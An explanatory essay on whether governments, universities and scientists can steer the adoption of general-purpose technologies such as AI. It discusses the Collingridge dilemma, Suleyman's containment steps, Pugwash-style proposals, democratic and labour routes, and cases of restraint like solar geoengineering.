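# Whether public institutions and education systems can steer the adoption of transformative technologies

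## What does it mean to steer the adoption of a technology?

Steering a technology means acting deliberately to change whether and how fast people adopt it, which version they get or what they use it for, compared with what would have happened otherwise. People, firms or states adopt a technology when they start using it, and researchers call its spread through a population diffusion. Governments routinely steer technologies when they license medicines, subsidise insulation and regulate where carmakers put lights. It is less clear that governments, schools, universities and scientific bodies can steer technologies used across most of the economy, such as electricity, computing and perhaps artificial intelligence. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions.

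The four targets are easy to confuse. A ban on selling fireworks to the public targets *whether* households have them. A rebate on heat pumps mostly affects *how fast* people adopt them, since many buyers would have got one anyway when their old boiler failed. When the European Union made USB-C the common charging port for phones, it changed *which version* people bought but wasn't trying to change how many phones they owned. Drink-driving laws target the *use* of cars, without changing the cars or taking them away from drivers.

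A measure's effect can depend on how long it lasts. A moratorium, or temporary halt, changes only the timing of adoption if everyone adopts the technology as soon as the halt ends. If governments keep renewing it, or something better turns up in the meantime, it may change whether people adopt the technology at all. "Restraint" can mean either forgoing a technology that seemed feasible and valuable or delaying it, which is one reason arguments about restraint so often go unresolved.

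The instruments for steering adoption are familiar. A ban removes the legal market. A licence allows an activity on certain conditions, and the authority can withdraw it. Subsidies lower the price for the buyer or the risk for the maker, and public purchasing can create a market before private customers exist. Standards fix features of the product, so they mainly affect which version is adopted. Training changes who can use a technology and how well. Professional norms, the things doctors, engineers or teachers expect of one another, affect use, and they can work even where there are no inspections. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer, in a 2018 chapter for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, define technology governance broadly enough to cover all of this, including what firms, civil society and professional communities do. Education systems control much of the training, have a large say over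 the norms, and are also big customers.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these instruments face a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a harm, people have to know that the technology will cause it and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

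Collingridge's example was the car. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells it, changing the design or use of cars in 1908 would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everybody can see the damage, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge blamed what he called entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

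Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought it hopeless to improve prediction, which is what most other attempts to escape the dilemma try to do. A mistake in such a decision comes to light quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime and costs little to undo. In practice, this means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, it means choosing the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice was wrong. Collingridge also drew a list of warning signs from cases that included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling give these signs as long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

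Flexibility costs money because small units give up economies of scale. Croy objects that picking the most correctable path means estimating such costs, which requires the knowledge that Collingridge says is missing. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor the air for it or repair the damage. Croy adds that a developer in a hurry, such as one seeking a cure for AIDS, may reasonably accept less flexibility. His own, more modest proposal is to keep some correctable options among those under development and to accept that ignorance comes in degrees. For example, the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

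Croy is right that correctability cannot replace prediction, but a planner can often judge correctability from the type of project, which weakens the objection. Genus and Stirling argue that knowledge of a class of similar decisions can help planners avoid big mistakes even when they lack knowledge of the particular technology. For example, if a system takes fifteen years to build and has no second use, a planner can know that abandoning it will be costly without foreseeing what will go wrong.

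Forecasters may also be better at predicting what a technology will be able to do than how people will use it. Croy quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who expected in 1979 that by 2020 or shortly after, students would hold something like a Socratic dialogue with a computer tutor. That was a rather good forecast of what machines would be able to do, but a school board could not have learned from it what pupils would do with them.

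Later writers have tried to move the discussion into the process of invention. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer recommend involving citizens in setting research agendas, testing products under real conditions before a wide release, and writing social values into designs and standards. In the same chapter, David Guston of Arizona State University argues for building the capacity to think through plausible futures, and names public education as one place to build it. He claims only that this is the best hope of living within the dilemma, not that it resolves it. Genus and Stirling argue that Collingridge wanted the people affected to have a say but never explained how anyone would identify them beforehand, or how they would prevail against more powerful companies and ministries.

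### Lock-in and the learning curve

Entrenchment is closely related to what economists call lock-in, in which past investment, skills and habits make a technology hard to leave. Even a hospital that chose its records system well can become locked in after training its staff on it, storing twenty years of files in it and buying equipment that connects to it. The hospital may keep the system long after a better one appears, and switching gets harder each year.

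The learning curve makes this stronger. For many manufactured goods, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles. If it falls by 20% per doubling, the cost after *n* doublings is 0.8 to the power *n* times the starting cost. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times the initial output, a unit costs about 11% of its starting cost. Suppose a new technology is inherently better and starts at half the old one's starting cost. It is still nearly five times as expensive as the old one is today. If the old technology's cost stopped falling, the new one would need about seven doublings to catch up, and no private buyer has much reason to pay for them.

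A government might subsidise a technology that is currently a bad buy because early adoption can bring down its cost. These reductions remain when the subsidy ends, which gives public bodies more leverage than their budgets would suggest. They should be wary for the same reason, since money spent early on the wrong version helps to lock that version in. Costs also don't always fall as adoption grows, and nuclear power is the usual counterexample.

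### Does technology follow its own path?

People who doubt that institutions can steer the adoption of a technology usually hold some form of technological determinism, a label that covers two claims. The first is that a society's technology shapes its politics, economy and culture. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) dates the modern debate over this claim to Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. The second claim is that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people decide. Only the second is a reason to doubt that steering can work. The first is a reason to try, because it would mean that technology has large effects on society.

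Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make one of the most forceful arguments that technology follows a fixed path. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that inventions depend on earlier ones, and that once those exist, several people tend to make the same invention at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did with irrigation, street grids and currency. They also argue that any country that refuses a technology with large economic or military advantages will fall behind those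 that accept it, so bans can delay such a technology but cannot prevent it.

There is plenty of evidence of simultaneous invention. Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton mapped parallel discovery across 1,546 cases, but these came from catalogues of simultaneous inventions, so the number alone cannot show how common simultaneity is. More importantly, this evidence concerns invention rather than adoption. Two men devised the telephone at the same time, so stopping either of them would have achieved little, but that did not determine who got telephones, when, at what price or under what rules.

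Competition is the serious part of the argument because it affects adoption directly. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology faster when competition among states is stronger, since leaders want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. This supports what Barnett and colleagues say about competitive pressure. It also weakens their argument slightly, because leaders respond to that pressure by enacting policies to speed adoption, which means governments can influence adoption, at least in the direction that rivalry favours.

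The opposing view is that societies shape their technologies, and its standard example is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) uses it to show that social groups can interpret the same object differently, and that a design settles only when the relevant groups regard the problem as solved. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts that in the late nineteenth century many rival machines had an equal claim to the name "bicycle". The air-filled tyre was one of the disputed features. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. The tyre won acceptance when racers found that it was fast, an advantage Dunlop had not been seeking.

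The groups were arguing about whom the tyre was better for, and the outcome might have been different if speed had not mattered. This weakens the determinist's reply that the better tyre was always going to win.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago adds cases in which people had a technology within reach and did not adopt it. Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys and built long paved roads but did not use carts. His best example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete. He also accuses his opponents of making a claim that nothing could refute, since they can say that a technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage and that one people have not yet adopted is merely late. In *No True Scotland*, Maas worries similarly about dismissing inconvenient societies as not properly technological,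 and finds no principled way to exclude them.

The complaint is fair, because Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparent counterexample and then set it aside on the grounds that only a generation has passed, and a forecast without a date is very hard to get wrong. But Drago's cases mostly concern the order in which technologies arrive and which version wins. They do not show a society permanently giving up a powerful technology that had no substitute. Both sides accept that people can change the speed of adoption, and Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can change how a technology is used. They also concede that a society can do without a technology such as nuclear power when coal or gas will do the job nearly as cheaply. The remaining dispute, which is narrower than either essay's rhetoric suggests, is whether anyone can permanently hold back a technology that gives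 its users a large, quick advantage and has no substitute.

### How could anyone tell that steering had worked?

A policy's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose a state restricts a classroom app, and the share of teachers using it still rises from 20% to 30%. Over the same period, the share rises from 20% to 45% in a similar state with no restriction. The restriction probably held use down by 15 percentage points, even though use rose. That estimate depends on the assumption that use would otherwise have grown equally in both states, which is doubtful if the restricting state acted because its teachers already disliked the app.

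Natural experiments avoid some of these problems. They compare people who differ only in whether the policy happened to reach them, for instance because of a cut-off date or a lottery for places in an oversubscribed scheme. In a randomised trial, the researchers themselves decide at random who gets the policy, which is the surest way to rule out other explanations.

Trials work best for small questions, such as how a piece of software affects test scores, which a trial in forty schools can measure. A global treaty cannot be tested this way because there is no comparison group. For one-off decisions, the evidence has to come from documents and timing, and from checking other explanations, such as whether the technology failed to work, cost too much or had no buyers. A campaign against a product has not steered its adoption if nobody wanted the product anyway.

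Even with good data, measuring too early can mislead badly. The spread of a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, with hybrid maize as the classic case, and the simplest formula for it is the logistic:

share = K / (1 + exp(-b(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, the share of the population that will eventually adopt; b sets how steep the rise is; and t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Adoption grows slowly at first because few people have the technology to show others, and slowly at the end because few are left to persuade. For example, we can compare two policies when K = 90%, b = 0.5 a year and t0 = 10. One delays t0 by three years, and the other lowers the ceiling to 60% without changing the timing.

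| Year | No policy | Three-year delay | Ceiling cut to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 45% | 16% | 30% |
| 15 | 83% | 66% | 55% |
| 25 | 90% | 90% | 60% |

In year 10, the delay looks like a much stronger policy than the lower ceiling, and it continues to look stronger until the middle of the fourteenth year. By year 25, the delay has almost no remaining effect, while the lower ceiling still keeps 30% of the population from adopting. An evaluator who stopped at year 10 would mistake a postponement of adoption for a lasting limit on it.

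Even careful statistics on the early years cannot show an evaluator whether adoption has a lower ceiling or just started later. Far below the ceiling, the adoption curve is nearly exponential, so either change multiplies the share of adopters by a constant. Cutting the ceiling from 90% to 60%, for example, looks the same as a delay of about ten months. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to wait longer or use another kind of evidence, such as whether people who have not adopted the technology intend to.

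A delay can still be worthwhile if the technology is harmful or if people use the time to make a safer version. The three-year delay in this example reduces total use by as much as if the entire population had gone without the technology for 2.7 years. But the curve shows only how many people use the technology. Two school systems where 90% of pupils use a chatbot are at the same point on the curve, even if pupils in one write their essays before asking the chatbot for criticism and pupils in the other have it write the essays.

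## Who wants schools and scientists to steer advanced AI, and how is it supposed to work?

Most people who want institutions to steer advanced AI accept that it will spread, but they hope to slow it down, make it safer or more useful, or change how people use it. They disagree mainly about who has the power to do this. Mustafa Suleyman looks to governments and the people who build AI, while Fadi Chehadé would begin with two dozen independent scientists. Verity Harding relies on democratic politics, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson rely on organised workers and citizens. Schools and universities play a surprisingly small part in these plans, and the fullest case for them comes from people who work in universities.

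### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and possibly close down a technology. A government can have this ability without using it, so a state that could shut down a technology but lets it run has contained it in Suleyman's sense, although it has not steered it.

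Suleyman begins his case that containment has failed by arguing that almost every foundational technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. Brad Worley, who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University, reports that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world, and that he cites the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing as an example of failed containment. Inventors also lose control of what they make. In an excerpt that Rowe (2025) reprints in *From the Page*, Suleyman recalls that Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted music.

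The list of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a technology that some society stopped early would never have spread widely enough to be included.

Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, will be even harder to contain because they let small groups do great damage, improve very fast, have uses almost everywhere, and can increasingly act without people. He also considers moratoria unlikely because states and companies have so much to gain from these technologies.

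He still insists that containment must be possible, because he finds every alternative unacceptable. If these technologies spread freely, somebody may cause a catastrophe with them. He describes a seminar at which a professor claimed that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. If governments respond by watching everyone all the time, they create a dystopia. If societies stop developing new technology, he expects them to stagnate and become prone to collapse. All this shows is that people need containment, which is no reason to think they can have it. The argument therefore depends on his ten steps, which he orders outwards from the few people who build AI to society as a whole:

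1. Technical safety: a research programme on the scale of Apollo, a legal minimum for what companies spend on safety, and a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: experts test AI systems, partly by attacking them, to check that the safety measures work.
3. Choke points: governments slow development by controlling scarce inputs such as advanced chips, which very few firms can make.
4. Makers: developers take responsibility for proving that their systems are safe, and critics help to build them.
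5. Businesses: companies adopt structures that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Government: states build AI themselves, license it, record the harm it does, tax capital and automation, and pay for retraining.
7. Alliances: countries agree on common limits, as they did for nuclear weapons, and create an authority to audit AI.
8. Culture: researchers admit their failures and share what they learn from them.
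9. Movements: the public puts pressure on everyone else.
10. Coherence: the other nine steps reinforce one another.

Most of these "containment" steps would change how fast AI arrives or which version people get. Only licences and treaties could keep a system off the market altogether.

None of Suleyman's steps is devoted to schools. Education appears in the retraining he wants governments to fund, and the ninth step implicitly depends on it. *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours' summary of its 2023 interview with him, describes that step as a mass movement that understands AI and can demand the necessary controls. Somebody would have to teach the public that much about AI, and schools are the obvious candidates.

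Suleyman thinks critics should become practitioners, because he has little faith in people who only write frameworks for oversight or articles calling for regulation. But a critic who joins an AI company gains a reason to keep building. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman why he was urging delay while his company at the time, Inflection, might soon train a model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4. Suleyman replied that the main danger was the spread of such power and that training the model was not dangerous in itself. He added that others would build these models if he did not, and that taking part let him influence the rules, as it did when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

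One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that only a handful of companies were in the race, so a chief executive could at least try to agree on a slowdown with the others before calling it hopeless. This objection is stronger than Suleyman's claim that others would go ahead anyway. Every company in the race could use that claim as an excuse, and his own third step is about slowing them down.

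Suleyman's proposals for governments have a similar problem. He wants them to license AI, build it and negotiate treaties about it, but he argues that they already face declining trust, inequality and polarised politics. *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, in Business Monthly, also quotes him dismissing regulation as the "pessimism-averse" answer, meaning one that lets people avoid thinking about bad outcomes.

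### Are the steps realistic?

In *AI's Wave*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) find Suleyman's warnings more convincing than his remedies, many of which they call naive. They object to the Apollo comparison because putting a man on the moon was a daunting but well-defined problem. AI safety seems to them more like ending poverty, a contrast they take from the economist Richard Nelson's writing on "the moon and the ghetto". They call AI safety a wicked problem, meaning that people disagree even about what would count as a solution.

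Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. They point out that the "we" whom Suleyman repeatedly asks to act is sometimes Suleyman and his co-author, sometimes AI researchers, sometimes the West and sometimes all of humanity. Suleyman admits that no functioning "we" exists and proposes to build one. Mitcham and Fuchs wonder whether he shares the aversion to pessimism he criticises in others.

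Several of the steps arguably don't need a worldwide "we". A single government can require audits, and a few governments can restrict exports of advanced chips because so few firms make them. Some safety research is also rather like the moon landing, because engineers can test the result, such as whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Mitcham and Fuchs accept that European and American efforts to regulate AI can be read as attempts at the sixth and seventh steps. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* calls the ten steps "generally sensible". Worley thinks most of them are grandiose and largely unattainable, but accepts them as a starting point.

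But this reply conflicts with part of Suleyman's argument. He holds that no single step is enough and that one mistake could be disastrous. If he is right, audits and export controls without a treaty may only postpone the disaster. If the harms from AI vary in size, however, carrying out four of the steps well would be worth a lot even if the other six failed. Much of the disagreement about whether his plan is worth trying depends on which of these is true.

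### A new Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Nova Scotia to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. *AI's Pugwash Moment* (Slaughter and Chehadé, 2023) calls for a similar movement on AI. Anne-Marie Slaughter used to direct policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé used to run ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The movement would bring together scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent. Scores of initiatives to govern AI already exist, so it would mostly connect the people behind them, get them to agree on measures and see those measures widely carried out.

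They want different institutions for different jobs. A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, would gather evidence of harm. Because such a body cannot act quickly on what it learns, they also want an international authority that can make and implement decisions, such as "a functioning UN Security Council". Networks with regional hubs would spread useful applications. To harmonise regulation, they prefer a looser network of self-governing groups, like those that manage the internet's technical systems.

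The authority is the hardest part to imagine, as the word "functioning" implies, and the internet's institutions are a poor guide to building it. Slaughter and Chehadé mention that ICANN refused a 2022 request from Ukrainian officials to remove Russia's .ru domain from the internet's master directory. Refusing kept the internet unified, but a loose network can stay out of a conflict much more easily than it can stop a company from releasing a model.

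A year later, Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, proposed a much narrower approach in which no more than two dozen scientists would write a set of rules. They would come from the main countries developing AI and be free of commercial and political pressure. Companies would adopt the rules voluntarily, and governments would legislate only when necessary. Chehadé thinks governments are too slow to write the rules and companies too busy competing, and that both need limits on their own use of AI. As evidence that scientists can do this, he credits them with the guardrails on nuclear weapons through Pugwash, on DNA research through the 1975 Asilomar conference, and on the early internet.

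In each case, Chehadé leaves out the counterfactual. He also expects businesses in the race to build AI to follow rules written by two dozen people who have no power over them, even though he says safety is bound to be a low priority for most of those businesses.

Independent experts may be hard to find, too. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that about 70% of people who finish a PhD in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago. Chehadé holds up Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so he could speak his mind, as the right kind of scientist. Leaving out the philosophers and humanitarians would probably make agreement easier, but it would weaken the group's claim to speak for everyone who has to live with its rules.

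The original Pugwash organisation has also taken up AI, mainly in relation to nuclear weapons. In July 2026, it gathered 20 specialists in Rome for a one-day discussion of both technologies. It then helped organise a three-day meeting with Nobel laureates, religious leaders and people from the AI industry, which it describes in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Other scientists have tried to reach a consensus on AI more generally. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, presents one group's statement calling for global governance of AI's risks. None of these meetings or statements gives scientists the rule-writing role that Chehadé has in mind.

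### Politics as the source of power

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, describes a problem with all these plans. Users have a stake in how companies develop AI but almost no leverage over them, and the companies, which could limit AI themselves, have no interest in limits that would reduce their profits. Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, and Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, look to politics to give the public that leverage.

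Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) draws on three technologies of the late twentieth century. As Chesterman recounts, she argues that American presidents balanced defence with international cooperation during the space race, which led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. After the first IVF birth in 1978, Britain licensed embryo research and banned experiments on embryos older than fourteen days. Her third example is ICANN, which grew out of unglamorous meetings between people from many countries and organisations. She concludes that democracies can set boundaries for a new technology if enough citizens take part and politicians are willing to lead.

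Chesterman calls these "curious examples" for an argument about public participation, because one man's company now dominates the American space programme, reproductive rights bitterly divide American politics, and the internet's openness has helped companies to spy on people and sell their attention. He adds that fertility treatment had an unusually clear purpose, which made it easier to agree on limits. That is a good reason to doubt that the British method would work for AI. His objection about American reproductive rights is weaker, because Harding's example is a British law, and its fourteen-day limit could work in Britain despite the disagreement in America.

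Her examples have another weakness. Although she addresses the public, much of her story is about leaders, including three presidents, Margaret Thatcher and Baroness Warnock, who helped bring about the compromise on embryos. If the technologies turned out well because of those particular people, asking citizens to get involved will not be enough.

Acemoglu and Johnson pay more attention to how people without official power can gain influence. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they dispute the assumption that technology that raises productivity also raises wages. As Chesterman summarises them, workers and citizens in early industrial societies gained a larger share of the benefits by organising and challenging elites' choices. Journalists, unions and a wider political movement later helped check the American industrialists of the late nineteenth century, through measures such as antitrust law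 and campaign finance reform. Economists call one group's ability to push back against another countervailing power.

They are mainly concerned with which kind of AI companies build. They want tools that help people do their jobs, and they object that too much effort has gone into replacing workers or monitoring those who remain. Some of this bias comes from tax. They estimate that an American company that buys equipment or software to automate a task pays a fifth of the tax it would pay if it hired workers instead. They propose to reduce this advantage, tax digital advertising and refuse patents for surveillance technology. Unlike Suleyman, they do not support a tax on automation itself.

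Chehadé would trust the people who understand AI best to write the rules. Acemoglu and Johnson think deluded technology leaders can do great harm when nobody can stop them. In their view, understanding AI doesn't guarantee good judgement about who should benefit from it, so experts need opponents with some power.

Chesterman worries most that these opponents are now weak. Journalism is in decline, and he considers the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which sought limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting, a rare case of American workers exercising real power. He also notes that Acemoglu and Johnson largely ignore the problem's global side. They think redirecting technology in the West would probably work even if China continued with automation and surveillance, because they see China as a follower in most frontier technologies. That reason no longer applies if China takes the lead in a technology.

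### Four routes through education

Education could affect AI by informing voters, training workers, teaching professional norms or supporting independent critics. People who call for "AI education" often don't distinguish between these, although they work differently and can even conflict.

The route through voters is the closest to Harding's argument. Pupils and students learn how AI works and how it affects society, then use that knowledge to demand better laws. Belic and Maheshwari (2026), philosophers at two Dutch universities, make a case of this kind in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*. They object to treating students only as future employees when they are also citizens and voters. They want students to learn how companies train AI systems, when and why the systems fail, and how they affect privacy, the environment and work. They think a dedicated course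 would be enough for at least some subjects. But to change policy, the students would also have to care enough about AI for it to affect their votes, and have a party to vote for that would act on it. This would take years even if it worked.

The second route is to train people to use AI at work. *Charting a Path Forward for Ontario Universities in the Age of AI*, from the Council of Ontario Universities, argues that universities should supply talent and AI literacy, and says they are helping to accelerate AI adoption in sectors such as advanced manufacturing and defence. A seven-member task force led by Vivek Goel, the president of the University of Waterloo, produced the report (Education News Canada, 2026). *Universities urged to work together to ramp up AI adoption*, in University Affairs, reports that the task force also asked governments to fund AI skills and make it easier to turn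 university research into commercial products. The council wants adoption to be responsible, but skilled workers mostly affect how fast AI spreads and how well people use it, so this route would not suit someone who wanted to slow AI down.

Belic and Maheshwari doubt that universities should train people in particular AI tools. Nobody knows which AI skills employers will want in five years, and AI companies may be trying to automate the work students are training for. They would leave such training to employers and have universities teach knowledge and reasoning, which students also need to judge an AI system's answers. Their objection applies less to courses in statistics or machine learning, which will still be useful when today's tools are gone.

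Professional norms are a third route. A university might train computer scientists to expect certain safety tests before a release, much as medical schools teach doctors to expect consent before an operation. The provost of Toronto Metropolitan University comes close to this idea in *Universities must steer AI in the public interest*, a University Affairs article that argues universities should show what responsible development and deployment look like. She also asks whether university researchers, who first developed many of the systems that companies now sell, moved too fast.

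Suleyman's eighth step relies on something similar, since he wants everyone working on these technologies to believe in safety. But AI developers usually need no licence, so they can't lose one for ignoring professional rules, as doctors can. A graduate who refuses to release an unsafe product may be overruled or replaced by someone willing to release it.

The same provost argues for universities as independent critics. She thinks companies find it hard to keep asking ethical questions because markets reward speed, scale and dominance, whereas universities can slow down and question. For their criticism to change AI, academics must be able to study the systems properly, and someone with power, such as a regulator or a court, must act on what they find.

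Money makes the first part difficult. According to Chesterman, the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. That year, the average industry model was 29 times larger than the average academic one. Critics don't always need to build a model to find its faults, but they need access, and the company that made the model can often decide whether to grant it.

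### Who is shaping whom?

All four routes assume that universities influence how society uses AI. Belic and Maheshwari worry that AI companies are influencing universities instead. They point out that OpenAI's vice-president of education has told universities what their purpose should be and what they should teach. In their view, corporate leaders have no obvious standing to decide this, and the authority belongs to students, educators, policymakers and civil society. They think students should have opportunities to experiment with AI, but fear that universities will come to depend on privately owned tools and pay for training that companies ought to provide themselves.

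This would damage some routes more than others. A university that buys its AI from one company and takes research money from another could still train skilled workers, perhaps more easily than before, but it would find it harder to criticize either company independently.

Their example shows that AI companies are trying to influence universities, but not that they succeed. Ontario's universities have made faster adoption one of their goals, but they might have done so without any pressure from AI companies, since governments want economic growth and students want jobs. The worry would be hard to dismiss if universities that signed contracts with AI companies then changed their courses or published less critical research, while similar universities did not.

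Researchers could test the other claims in a similar way, because each proposal implies that something would be different if it worked.

| Proposal | How it should work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, from Suleyman and Bhaskar | Governments, developers and the public slow AI and make it safer through steps that reinforce one another | Governments impose audits and chip controls, but dangerous capabilities spread as fast as they would have without them |
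| A new Pugwash, from Slaughter and Chehadé | A broad network of experts gets existing initiatives to agree on measures and carry them out | The experts agree, but countries' rules and practices stay as far apart as before |
| Rules written by scientists, from Chehadé | Independent scientists set limits that companies adopt voluntarily | Companies accept the limits, then break them when a rival gets ahead |
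| Democratic boundaries, from Harding | Citizens take part and political leaders turn a compromise into law | Large majorities want limits for years, but legislatures do not pass them |
| Countervailing power, from Acemoglu and Johnson | Organised workers and citizens change the incentives, so companies build tools that help workers | Industries with strong unions automate in the same way as similar industries without them |
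| Informed voters, from Belic and Maheshwari | Students learn about AI's effects and demand better policy | Students who take the courses vote and campaign no differently from similar students who do not |
| Skilled workers, from the Council of Ontario Universities | Graduates help employers to adopt AI sooner and use it better | Firms that hire these graduates adopt AI no sooner, and use it no better, than similar firms |
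| Professional norms, from the Toronto provost | Developers learn responsible habits in training and keep to them at work | Developers with this training release the same products as those without it |
| Independent critics, from the Toronto provost | Academics find problems, and companies or regulators fix them | Academics publish strong evidence of harm, but nobody with power acts on it |

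## Have societies held back technologies that were useful and within reach?

Societies have held back useful technologies that were within reach on several occasions, though clear cases are rarer than the lists of them suggest. Most of the examples come from two surveys. In March 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. His colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them the next month in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists many more cases but gives each only a line or so.

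### How the surveys chose their cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked promising ones to study. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts lists the three finished studies alongside candidates it hasn't investigated, including airships, fracking and nuclear explosives in construction.

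This search covered only cases of restraint, so it can show that restraint happens and how it works, but not how often. Estimating how often would also require counting the tempting technologies that people adopted.

Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, but he also lists long delays, some of which involved no such decision. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was invented in 1733, seemingly because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other entries are closer to his definition. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon, and Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. Maas gives each of these a single line, which isn't enough to tell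 whether fear of the consequences stopped them or the generals had no use for them.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, usually by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Dimmer sunlight might also cost up to about $100 billion a year in lost solar power and crops. The risks include shifts in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer and dependence on a technology that would be hard to stop using.

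On those figures, the benefits appear to far exceed the cost, but no single actor would receive the trillions. Heninger considered who might fund the project. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10 billion to $25 billion a year and might gain if a cooler planet reduced the pressure on fossil fuels, but they would risk a backlash in their main markets. Large countries are the most likely to act, and he estimates that each would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total estimated benefit.

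Scientists first held geoengineering back by not writing about it. Until 2006, publishing research on it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published on the subject, and by 2009 researchers were producing more than 50 papers a year. Korzekwa concludes that scientific communities are small enough for one prestigious member to change what the rest will discuss. Interest might have grown anyway as the planet warmed, but the increase was large and fast.

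After that, the resistance moved from journals to outdoor experiments. Heninger counts two attempts to test stratospheric injection outdoors between 2010 and early 2023, neither of which went ahead. He gives two reasons. First, most climate scientists oppose the technology, and they write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which don't recommend such experiments. Government funders seem to follow that advice. Second, environmental groups, often alongside indigenous groups, campaign against particular experiments and persuade advisory committees or governments to reject them.

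Large countries seem unwilling to deploy the technology without outdoor tests of its risks. Korzekwa points out that the objection to such tests is circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown the technology is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. But some opponents have a different worry, which more safety data would not answer. Katharine Ricke, a geoengineering researcher quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), calls the anxiety about what such experiments "will lead to next" very well founded.

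Scientific norms have little influence on people outside science. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The company hoped the balloons would burst and begin to cool the planet, though a few balloons can't do that. It didn't need approval from a journal editor or research council to release them.

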